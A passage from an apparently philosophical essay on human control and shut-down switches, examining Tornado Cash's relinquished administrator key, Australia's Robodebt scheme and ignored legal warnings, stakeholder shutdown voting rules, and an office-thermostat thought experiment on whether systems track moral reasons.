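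Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a record of transactions that thousands of computers copy and update under shared rules. Ethereum's record also holds programs, called *smart contracts*, which anyone can run by sending them a transaction. Nobody can edit a smart contract's code once it is on the blockchain, but programmers often include a function that pauses the contract or replaces part of it with new code. Only the holder of a secret *administrator key* can use such a function, and a key that can pause the whole contract is a shut-down button.

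Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who knows which account is Ana's can see what she has and where she sends it. To hide this, she can put one ether, Ethereum's currency, into a Tornado Cash pool that accepts only deposits of that size. She keeps a secret code for her deposit. A week later she withdraws one ether to a new account by submitting a mathematical proof. The proof shows that she knows the code for one of the deposits, but not which one. If the pool holds 200 deposits, an observer with no other clues has a 1 in 200 chance of picking hers, and the same odds apply to a thief's deposit.

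At first the developers had a key that let them replace the contract code that checked these proofs. They could have used it to approve false proofs and empty the pools, as could anyone who stole the key or forced them to hand it over. Ana therefore had good reason to want the key gone. In May 2020, the developers installed the final cryptographic settings, which more than 1,100 volunteers had helped generate, and transferred their powers over the pools to an address that nobody can use.

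### What the developers could still change

The developers had given up the pools but not everything around them:

| Part | What it does | Who could change or stop it after May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ether pools | Hold deposits, check proofs and pay out | Nobody acting alone |
| Pool for USDC, a digital dollar | Does the same for USDC | Nobody could change the pool, but Circle, the company that issues USDC, could freeze the money in it |
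| Main website | Prepares deposits and withdrawals for users | The developers, though anyone could run a copy |
| List of "relayers", who send withdrawals for a fee | Lets users withdraw to an empty account | From 2022, holders of TORN, a token the developers had launched, by vote |

The difference between the website and the pools became important in 2022. That March, North Korean hackers stole about $600 million from a network behind an online game and began moving it through Tornado Cash. In April the developers set the website to refuse accounts on the American sanctions list, but the pools still accepted money from those accounts. A hacker could get round this block by using another copy of the website, or by first moving the money to an account not yet on the list.

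A year later, an attacker hid malicious code in a proposal that TORN holders approved, and gained enough votes to take over the voting system. The attacker could take TORN that voters had locked up, but couldn't take users' ether from the pools, because nobody held a key to them.

### Sanctions on a program

On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. That was roughly the total amount that had passed through it, and the analytics firm Elliptic estimated that at least about $1.5 billion was criminal. According to the law firm Steptoe, the office had never sanctioned a decentralised protocol before, and critics objected that it was targeting code rather than people. The main website went offline and Circle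 froze about $75,000 of USDC, but the ether pools kept working.

Six users sued the Treasury after it sanctioned Tornado Cash, which one of them had used to donate anonymously to Ukraine. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) explains that Tornado Cash had both changeable and unchangeable contracts when it was sanctioned, but that the users based their case on the unchangeable ones.

The Treasury can block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. It argued that the contracts qualified because the organisation behind Tornado Cash profited from them. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because nobody can own the unchangeable contracts or exclude others from using them (Greenberg Traurig, 2024). The judges accepted that criminals use such software, but thought it was for Congress to change the law.

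The ruling was about ownership, though people often cite it as proof that nobody controls Tornado Cash. Someone who hires a car controls it without owning it. Still, the court's reason for denying ownership, that nobody can keep anyone out, is also a reason to deny control. That reason doesn't apply to the website, whose developers could and did turn people away.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions on all of Tornado Cash, not only the contracts in the case, on 21 March 2025. In April a federal judge in Texas barred the Treasury from reimposing them.

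### The case against Roman Storm

Reed Smith pointed out that the ruling left prosecutors largely free to pursue the people involved. They had already charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's three founders, in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the general issue at his trial was whether people who create privacy software can be criminally liable for what others do with it.

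The prosecution and the defence described different systems. Storm's lawyers argued that he had written software and that users moved their own money with it. He never held users' ether and could not have frozen or returned it, so the defence said he was not transmitting anything. Prosecutors treated Tornado Cash as a business made up of the website, the relayers and the pools. Storm and his partners ran the website, paid to keep it online, released new versions and hoped to profit from TORN. Prosecutors said the partners could have made it much harder for criminals to use the service and chose not to.

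In September 2024, before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges. She ruled that a business can transmit money without controlling it. Internet providers similarly carry messages they don't control. The ruling meant that the jury could convict Storm of unlicensed money transmission without deciding whether he controlled the pools.

The jury convicted Storm only on that charge, on 6 August 2025. *Rule 29 and Rule 33 Motions* (2025), from the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers like Storm, records that the jury could not reach a unanimous decision on money laundering or sanctions. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that prosecutors would bring no new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software if the accused lacked "custody and control" of users' assets. The department nevertheless decided to try Storm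 again on the two undecided charges.

Storm asked the judge to acquit him for lack of evidence. At a hearing in April 2026, many of her questions were about whether merely keeping Tornado Cash running or sending out software updates was a crime, according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*. In August she postponed the second trial to 26 April 2027 and had not yet ruled on his request, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports. He faces up to five years in prison on the charge the jury did agree on.

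The judge asked about work Storm kept doing after May 2020. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case if he had given up the key and stopped working on the project. His case is therefore a poor test of whether giving up a switch ends a person's legal responsibility, because he gave up only one of the things he controlled.

### Whether anyone controls it now

The developers can't step in, so they don't control the ether pools in Frankfurt's sense. Tornado Cash is therefore not a counterexample to the necessity claim. Someone who thinks people can exercise control in advance might still ask whether the developers control the pools as the commander in the valley controlled her drone. They chose exactly what the code would do, and it has done that reliably for years. But the commander's limits were narrow, whereas the pools have fixed deposit sizes and no limit on who uses them, how much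 money passes through or how long they run. The developers therefore have very little control in advance, if any.

Ethereum's users could also, in principle, change the pools. They changed Ethereum's record once, in 2016, to undo a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. Investors had put in ether worth about $150 million. The contract had a bug that let people withdraw money before it updated their balance, and on 17 June an attacker used it to withdraw the same money repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether. Alston, Killian and David judge in *Killswitch Protocols* that the theft was big enough to threaten Ethereum itself.

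Nobody had a key that could reverse the theft. But The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether locked for several weeks, and in that time developers wrote a new version of Ethereum's software. It included a one-off change that moved The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could withdraw their share. Most of the people running the network installed it on 20 July. Those who refused continued with the old record, where the theft still stands, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic. Programmers call this kind of split a *fork*.

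A fork could freeze Tornado Cash in the same way, but a fork is not a shut-down button, because no person can trigger one at will. The earlier fork took a month of argument and the agreement of most of the network, and it worked because the thief couldn't yet spend the money. Ethereum's users have much less reason to agree to freeze Tornado Cash, because many of them regard it as a legitimate way to keep their finances private.

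Without that agreement, even a large majority can do little. After the 2022 sanctions, many of the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks (the batches in which it records transactions) left out anything involving Tornado Cash. At the peak, they produced about three-quarters of all blocks. But a transaction needs only one willing producer, and a new block appears every 12 seconds. If one block in four would include it, the average wait is four blocks, or 48 seconds.

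The users together have a power over the pools that none of them has alone. It would be unfair to blame any one of them for not using it, since a user who installed different software alone would just end up on a network with no other users.

### Control over the release

The developers clearly controlled the decision to give up the key, whatever they can do now. Nobody forced them, they prepared for it over weeks, and they could have decided otherwise. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, they had regulative control over that decision.

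They also had more than two options. They could have kept a key that could stop new deposits but could not affect withdrawals. The pools would have had a safe state, because Ana could always have withdrawn her ether and nobody could have used the key to steal it. Or they could have set a limit in advance, such as a date after which the pools accepted no more deposits.

Either choice would have had drawbacks. Criminals, or a government that wanted to know where its critics' money went, could have pressured the holder of a shutdown key to use it. With a closing date, users would have had to move to new pools, and each move would have split them into smaller groups that were easier to trace. Later designs avoid some of these problems. In a 2023 paper, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and four others described pools in which an honest user can prove that her money did not come from a list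 of known thefts, without revealing which deposit was hers. It would be unfair to hold the developers in 2020 to an idea that nobody had yet worked out.

The developers' decision also had a limited effect, because it determined only whether their own pools had a switch. They had published their code, so anyone could have copied it, deleted the key and started a mixer that nobody could change.

### Whether giving up a switch ends responsibility

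The case for holding them responsible uses the idea behind tracing, that responsibility can reach back to an earlier choice, as it does with the drunk driver. Applied to Tornado Cash, it goes like this:

1. Until May 2020 the developers could change the pools.
2. They knew that criminals use mixers, and that without a key they could never shut criminals out of theirs.
3. They chose to give up the key anyway.
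4. People can't excuse themselves by pointing to an inability that they knowingly brought about.
5. So the developers can't excuse themselves by saying that they were unable to stop the thieves.

A Dutch court reasoned similarly in May 2024, when it convicted Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court said that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so. Pertsev appealed.

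The argument also has practical appeal, because if discarding a switch ended responsibility, anyone who wanted to launch something harmful could protect themselves by making it impossible to stop.

However, step 4 isn't true in general. Suppose a man sells his boat, and a year later sees a swimmer in trouble whom he could have reached with it. He can't help because he chose to sell the boat, but nobody would blame him, even though he knew at the time that he would be left without one. The drunk driver is different because drinking before a drive was already wrong. To blame the developers, one has to show that giving up the key was unreasonable in May 2020, not just that they couldn't stop the program later.

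People release many useful things that they can't recall. A locksmith who publishes a book on picking locks can't take back the copies that burglars own. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and it soon spread around the world. Customs investigators looked into whether he had exported it illegally, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Criminals have used PGP ever since, as have journalists and banks. If makers had to answer for every later use of things they couldn't recall, hardly anyone could publish software.

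The comparison with weapons that can't be recalled doesn't settle the matter either, because whoever launches such a weapon chooses where to send it. The developers of Tornado Cash didn't choose the thieves or their victims. Other people freely made those choices, which usually reduces the toolmaker's responsibility but doesn't always remove it.

The tracing argument therefore shows that "we can't stop it" is not a complete answer, because the developers must also be able to defend the decision that made it true. It does not establish that they are guilty. Their defence is fairly good, since the old key put every user's money at risk, and the attack on the voting system shows that the danger was real. That risk is a weaker justification for failing to keep a narrower key or set a closing date, and it does not justify what they later did with the website. They never gave up control of the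 website, and by spring 2022 they knew that the proceeds of one of the largest thefts in cryptocurrency history were passing through their service.

### A legal duty to keep a stop

Lawmakers can avoid disputes about discarded switches by forbidding people to discard them. The European Union did this for one kind of smart contract in Article 36 of its Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article covers people who sell applications that use smart contracts, or deploy smart contracts for others, to carry out an agreement to share data. Among other things, they must provide a way to terminate or interrupt the contract safely. For example, if a tractor maker uses a smart contract to send each machine's readings to a repair firm, there must be a way to stop the contract.

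Article 36 may not last. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting it without a replacement, as part of a package of changes to digital law. A June 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) repeated the Commission's reasons. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, but Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that negotiations must wait for Parliament's position, which he expects in February. Article 36 was therefore still in force at the start of December 2026.

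The Commission's main reason is that the duty to provide a stop is "potentially incompatible" with blockchains whose records nobody can change. It adds that the law leaves terms such as "robustness" undefined, and that firms have no agreed standards for checking their contracts. In its view, these uncertainties and costs discourage new businesses.

Brando Benifei, who wrote the European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), wants to keep the article. The opinion accepts that the legal uncertainty needs fixing, but argues that deleting the article would remove minimum safeguards that keep automated data sharing secure and controllable.

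Benifei has the stronger argument about incompatibility. A program stored on an unchangeable record can have a stop function if the programmer includes it from the start. Circle, for example, could freeze USDC even though nobody could freeze ether on the same blockchain. The duty does rule out contracts that their makers have made impossible for anyone to stop, but for data sharing that seems a small loss. A contract that stops sending tractor readings is in a safe state, and the two firms can send the data another way.

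The Commission's worry about cost is more serious, and someone must also hold the power to stop the system. Alston and colleagues point out that a single holder can act fast but may abuse the power, while a vote is slower and outsiders can capture it. They describe groups that bought enough voting tokens in organisations such as Rook and Mango, for less than the common funds were worth, to sway votes on how to spend those funds.

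Article 36 would not have applied to Tornado Cash, because Tornado Cash does not carry out data-sharing agreements. A similar duty to include a stop would be harder to justify for mixers, because whoever held the stop could do more harm with it. Limiting the stop to new deposits would protect the money already in the pools, but it would not protect someone like Ana from a government that closed the pools because it wanted to see whom she was paying.

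## Robodebt: objections that did not stop a system its owner could stop

Robodebt was an automated Australian government scheme that billed people for welfare payments they had supposedly received in error. Ministers could have ended it on any day of its four years, whereas the developers of Tornado Cash could say that they had no way to stop the pools. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before Robodebt began, that its method might be unlawful, but the government did not abandon the method until November 2019.

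A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, later investigated Robodebt. In its report, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### How an average becomes a debt

Australia reduces some welfare payments when the recipient earns money. By law, the reduction is worked out separately for each fortnight, so someone who earns nothing in a fortnight gets the full payment for it. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported wages to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. When the two reports didn't match, department staff used to review the most suspicious cases by hand, about 20,000 a year. If the recipient couldn't explain the gap, staff asked the employer for details.

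Robodebt replaced most of this work with a program. Unless the recipient went online and explained the discrepancy, the program averaged the employer's figure over the period the employer had given and treated the result as their actual earnings in each fortnight.

Suppose that Mia works from July to December, earning $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claiming nothing. In January she stops work to start a degree, and for the next 13 fortnights she claims a student payment of $500. Under a simplified version of the rules, the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 in a fortnight. She truthfully reports earning nothing, so the full $500 is correct each time. The program works it out differently:

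1. Mia's employer reported $13,000 for the tax year, which runs from July to June.
2. Divided by 26 fortnights, that is $500 a fortnight.
3. This is $350 above the threshold, so each student payment should have been $175 lower.
4. Over 13 fortnights, Mia has received $2,275 too much.
5. A 10% penalty for failing to report her earnings brings the debt to $2,502.50.

Mia owes nothing. The method would have worked if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, but many people on welfare don't. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that the method works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

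Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had a debt of $2,754. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the department had been writing to her old address, and it seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt. A news report in the AI Incident Database says the government eventually recalculated the debt as $1.48.

Mia could in principle clear her debt by producing payslips. But the department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, and its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department also left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to make people respond online. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

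### Five years of warnings

The Royal Commission's report describes a long series of warnings about averaging and what officials did about them:

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, doubt that averaging fits the law. | The proposal that reaches Cabinet in March 2015 doesn't mention averaging and says that no new law is needed. |
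| December 2016 to January 2017 | The media report plainly wrong debts, and the main council of welfare charities writes to the minister about averaging. | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics. |
| From 2017 | Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals rule that averaging is unlawful. | The Department of Human Services corrects the individual debts and keeps the method. |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible. | Nobody has the draft finalised or acts on it. |
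| March 2019 | Government solicitors say that averaging can't establish a debt in a court case brought by a recipient named Masterton. | The department recalculates the debt as zero, hoping to end the case, but asks for further advice. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, says that an average can't prove a debt without further evidence. | The government settles Amato's case and stops relying solely on averages. |

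The government had a working shut-down button and used it in January 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the Department of Human Services paused the online system to fix problems recipients had run into. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, reported that the system met legal requirements. The department then restarted it, still using averaging.

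When the Ombudsman asked about the 2014 legal advice, officials wrongly told him that the proposal had since changed in a way that met the lawyers' concerns. The anti-corruption commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues during work on the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people. For two years after the Ombudsman's report, ministers used it to answer almost everyone who questioned the scheme's legality.

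Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, first ruled against averaging on 8 March 2017, according to a minister's statement in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He did so four more times that year. The Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal rejected debts because they were based on averaging, according to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 cases, but the Royal Commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law.

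The tribunal's lower tier sat in private and didn't publish its decisions. An appeal by the department would have made Carney's reasoning public, but the department never appealed. Each person who won got a corrected debt, while the program kept making the same error with others.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with both sides' consent, that averaged income was not enough for an official to conclude that Amato owed a debt. A minister had already announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. Stopping the practice did not undo the damage, just as the cut-out switches on the 737 MAX left the stabilizer where MCAS had put it. In 2020 the government refunded about $746 million to some 381,000 people. It wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

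Compensation took longer. Recipients brought a class action, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* says represented about 648,000 people. The court approved a settlement in 2021, but the Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the recipients' lawyers had never seen. Two recipients applied to reopen the case because they no longer thought the settlement was fair, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains.

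The court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The new settlement contains no admission of liability. The people it covers include those who became mentally ill after a false debt contributed to a relative's death. The administrators expect to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

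### Whose control

The Australian government seems to have controlled Robodebt and used that control badly. If so, the case doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, since the government had both a switch and control. Whether ignoring a sound objection can itself show a lack of control is a separate dispute. But the government's control did not help Mia, who needed protection from the government.

People often call a system "under control" without saying whose control they mean. This rarely matters on a plane, because the pilots and passengers both want to land. In Robodebt, the people running the system wanted to recover money, while the people it affected wanted correct bills. A public assurance in 2018 that the scheme was under control could have been true if it meant control by the department, but false if it meant control by the people who received letters.

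"The government" also covers many people, who knew different things. Cabinet could have refused the scheme, but the proposal it approved left out both averaging and the legal doubts. Lawyers in one department knew why the scheme should stop but had no power to stop it. At Davis station, a rider who saw the trapped man could press the button, whereas in Canberra the people who knew of the problem often worked in different offices from those who could stop the scheme. That can't excuse everyone who had the power to act, because newspapers had reported the averaging by the end of 2016.

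Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition raises the same problem, because it requires a system to respond to the *relevant* human reasons. Robodebt responded to the wish for savings, though it saved less than its designers had promised. It did not respond to Parliament's reason for assessing income by the fortnight, which was to support people when they needed it. Parliament had written that choice into law, so its reason should have counted for more than a savings target.

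### Objections as a way to find missing reasons

The proposed remedy is contestability, or letting affected people's objections change the system. One could defend it simply as fair treatment. Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, argue instead from the limits of what designers can know:

1. An AI system acts well only if it takes account of the morally relevant reasons.
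2. Designers can't know all of those reasons beforehand.
3. When a system misses a relevant reason, what it does conflicts with what somebody needs, and that person is well placed to notice.
4. So objections from affected people are a way to find the missing reasons.
5. Finding them makes the system better only if someone then changes it.

The second step uses Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions before it acts. The bomb goes off while it is still reasoning, just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Designers can likewise miss something important by considering too little, or never finish because they try to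 consider everything.

Consulting people beforehand helps, but designers have to know whom to invite. Kuilman and colleagues mention recommendation software, which companies mostly design for adults although children use it too. Circumstances can also change. During wildfires in California, a navigation app sent drivers towards the fires.

Kuilman and colleagues want a designer to examine each objection, because software that sorted objections automatically could miss relevant reasons in the same way as the original system. The designer can then change the system's data, its goal, or the patterns it can detect. An objection from Mia could have led the department to collect fortnightly earnings, aim for correct debts rather than a savings figure, or have the program recognise a job that ended in December.

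The argument fits some of Robodebt's faults well. The program sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same wages twice. Nobody seems to have intended that, and people who received the bills were likely to notice it. But officials had known what was wrong with averaging since 2014, so they would have learned nothing new from Mia's objection. The scheme failed at the fifth step, and Kuilman and colleagues say much less about how to make an unwilling owner change a system than about how to find out what needs changing.

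Their condition at least shows what was wrong with the tribunal. Robodebt was contestable in the ordinary sense, since people could appeal and many won. But each win changed only that person's debt, not the method, so appeals could have continued for decades without improving the system. Carney himself came to doubt how much legal remedies can do, and in his *Carney Public Lecture 2025* (2026) he suggests that measures mostly outside the law may be a better answer to systemic injustice in social services.

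### What people need in order to object

Contestability also requires that ordinary people be able to object. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term visitors. They chose equal numbers with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Each read an invented letter in which their city said their home was an illegal holiday let and warned of a fine of up to €21,750. The researchers modelled the case on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed.

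Participants then saw a sheet describing the algorithm, including the weight it had given each fact about the property. The street, for example, had added 3.87 to the risk score. All of them first wanted to know why the city had singled them out, and they could not learn this from the weights. They wanted a concrete reason they could check or answer. One complained that the probability "could be based on a thousand things".

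Some participants began to question the algorithm itself only when they imagined that the city had flagged a home they had never rented out. Those who knew little about AI mostly didn't care how it worked, because they couldn't see how to use the information. Participants generally preferred a human reviewer who would listen, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought a group had a better chance than an individual of challenging the whole system. Several resented having to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

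Robodebt gave people almost none of this. Its debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and tribunal hearings were private, so it was hard to find out that hundreds of others had won on the same point. If Mia had known about those cases, she could have joined a group to challenge averaging itself, as the class action eventually did.

The interviews are limited evidence about welfare. All the participants had degrees, were used to digital services, and knew the penalty was imaginary. Some said they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the study. People living on benefits would probably need more help than these participants asked for. That help costs money, and Robodebt's expected savings depended on removing staff. The department ended up hiring many temporary workers to handle enquiries anyway.

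The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that automated decisions come with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important welfare decisions, and that the government consider a body that could audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for a law on automated government decisions.

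### Who should hold the stop

Better objections would not have helped if the department could still ignore them. An obvious response is to give someone else the power to stop the system. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger contrast two ways for several stakeholders to share that power. Any one of them can stop the system under *unilateral* shutdown, while *unanimous* shutdown requires them all to agree.

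Suppose five stakeholders judge a system independently. Each has a 0.8 probability of spotting a real hazard and a 0.05 probability of raising a false alarm when there is none. If any one of them can stop the system, it keeps running despite a hazard only when all five miss it, with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But the chance that at least one of them stops a safe system is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6%.

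If all five must agree, the chance of missing a hazard is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%, and false stops almost vanish. Rules between these extremes do better than one might expect:

| Stakeholders needed to stop the system | Real hazard missed | Safe system stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 0.03% | 22.6% |
| Any 2 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Any 4 | 26.3% | 0.003% |
| All 5 | 67.2% | 0.00003% |

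The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common hazards are. Suppose the stakeholders check the system 1,000 times and a real hazard is present 10 times. If any one of them can stop the system, they will almost certainly catch all 10 hazards, but they will also stop a safe system about 224 times. Requiring two people to agree cuts the false stops to about 22, and they will still probably catch every hazard. One person's objection can be enough to stop an escalator, because a false stop usually does little more than make riders walk. Someone running a chemical plant would want more agreement before an abrupt halt.

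Stopping Robodebt by mistake would only have delayed the collection of genuine debts, some of which dated from 2010, by a few more months. Failing to stop it meant sending false bills to hundreds of thousands of people. That is a good reason to let objections from very few people stop the scheme, but not to give every recipient a general stop. With 100 stakeholders and the same rate of false alarms, at least one of them would stop a safe system 99.4% of the time.

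Letting a recipient stop the recovery of her own debt would be more sensible. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency should not pursue a debt while it is in dispute, unless a law expressly allows it. This works like an override, so Mia would keep her tax refund while she looked for her payslips.

The calculation also assumes that the five stakeholders judge independently and honestly, and Robodebt's overseers often didn't. The Ombudsman relied on what officials told him, and others then relied on the Ombudsman. If all five repeat the same briefing, they are no better than one person, so the chance of missing a hazard is 20% under every rule in the table. If one of them benefits from the system and never votes to stop it, the group can't stop it under a unanimous rule. With unilateral shutdown, the other four would still miss a hazard only 0.16% of the time, but any of them could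 threaten to stop the system to get something unrelated.

Welfare law required officials to have "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions, but a ruling against the method didn't suspend it, so in practice the department could decide whether to stop. A stronger rule might require the department to appeal or stop using a method once, for example, three tribunal members had separately rejected it. Since 114 decisions had accepted averaging, such a rule could sometimes suspend a lawful scheme. The department could have prevented a suspension by appealing, which would have put the argument before the public in 2017.

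## The office thermostat: whether ignoring a reasonable objection means lacking control

The Australian government ignored good objections to Robodebt for years, yet it seems natural to say that the government controlled the scheme throughout. Some accounts of control make this harder to say, because they require a system to respond to the kind of reason such objections express. Wood, who defends advance limits on weapons, tests that requirement on a much smaller case, an office thermostat.

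The owner of an office sets the thermostat to 72°F (22°C), and it runs the heating and air conditioning to keep the room at that temperature. A colleague coming for a meeting has a medical condition and may fall ill if the room is too cold. That gives the owner a moral reason to turn the temperature up, but the thermostat has no information about the colleague.

Because such a simple device may tell us little about autonomous systems, Wood imagines a smarter thermostat, which senses how warm the owner is and uses machine learning to allow for her clothes or the sun through the window. It adjusts the temperature until the room feels like 72°F *to her*. On the day of the meeting she wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. She can change the setting only early in the morning, and she doesn't think of her colleague then, possibly just because she is forgetful.

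Wood holds that the thermostat is under meaningful human control and that the owner has failed in a duty. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A person controls a system if it carries out what they intend and they understand it well enough to foresee what it will do.
2. The thermostat keeps the room comfortable for the owner, as she intends, and she knows how it behaves.
3. So she controls the thermostat.
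4. The thermostat doesn't respond to her moral reason to keep her colleague warm, because it can't respond to moral reasons at all.
5. So a person can control a system that doesn't respond to the relevant moral reasons.
6. What went wrong is that the owner used her control carelessly.

The smarter thermostat doesn't fit well with Wood's own rule against weapons that keep learning after launch, since it may keep learning after it is installed. He could reply that it learns only how warm the owner feels and never changes its goal. In this example, the owner can also still intervene, since taking off her sweater could make the thermostat warm the room.

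### Why the thermostat may fail the tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition suggests the opposite verdict:

1. A system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
2. The colleague's condition is a relevant moral reason to keep the room warm.
3. The thermostat would have cooled the room whether he was ill, healthy or not coming at all.
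4. So it doesn't respond to that reason.
5. So it isn't under meaningful human control.

The third step concerns what the thermostat would have done in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took this kind of test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and they illustrate it with a tennis match. Someone watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal goes to make coffee when Federer is about to win. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and switches off. Later Federer does win this year's final. The viewer's belief that Federer won is true, but it isn't knowledge, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

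Suppose the owner happens to wear a thin shirt on the day of the meeting. The thermostat warms the room and her colleague is fine, but only by luck, since it would have chilled him if she had dressed differently. On the tracking view, the thermostat is no more under meaningful control that day than on a day when it chills him.

Wood thinks the condition rules out far too much. People have meaningful control over many things that can't track any reasons, moral or otherwise, and nothing in international law requires a weapon to track them.

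Part of the answer is that Wood looks only at the device. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the theory counts a technology's users, and the social arrangements around it, as parts of the system. An owner who checks her diary before she sets the thermostat forms a system with it, and that system responds to her colleague's condition. It can still meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirement if she forgets him once, because they require a response to reasons only across a wide enough range of circumstances. The system fails that requirement if she forgets every visitor.

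According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, people can also keep a machine under control by arranging its surroundings so that it seldom meets a situation it can't handle. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if it has its own lane. The owner could likewise hold her meetings in a warm room down the corridor. On their theory, then, Wood's thermostat is outside meaningful control only if the office has no reliable way of taking visitors' health into account.

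### Three things the objection could show

Suppose the colleague arrives and says the cold is making him ill. His objection could be evidence that the thermostat isn't doing what the owner intends, since she presumably didn't want to make anybody ill. Kuilman and colleagues' case for contestability relies on objections that reveal this kind of mismatch. But if she would be happy for him to be cold, his complaint only confirms that the thermostat is doing what she wants.

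His objection could instead be relevant to what "control" means. Imagine a man with a large dog who tells a nervous passer-by not to worry because the dog is under control. The dog obeys his every command, but he is in a bad mood and might order it to bite. He is right that the dog obeys him, but the passer-by took his claim as an assurance that she was safe. If a claim to control is an assurance, the speaker must be able to justify it to the people exposed to the system. The thermostat's owner can't do that while it is making her colleague ill.

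Or the objection may show only that the owner is misusing something she controls, which is Wood's view. The table compares the three for an owner who forgot her colleague and one who knew about his condition and didn't care:

| What the objection bears on | The owner forgot | The owner didn't care |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the thermostat does what she intends | She has less control than she thought | She has control |
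| Whether she can justify a claim to control | She lacks control | She lacks control |
| Whether she uses the thermostat rightly | She has control and was careless | She has control and was callous |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory seems to support more than one row of the table. They require a system to respond to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, which would include the colleague's condition whatever the owner wants. But in their example of an unlawful attack with a crude weapon, the commander has meaningful control because the weapon responds to her own bad reasons. By that standard, a callous owner may have more control over her thermostat than a forgetful one.

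### Whose reasons count

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the word "reason" is ambiguous here. A *motivating* reason is what moves a person to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In one of the paper's examples, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

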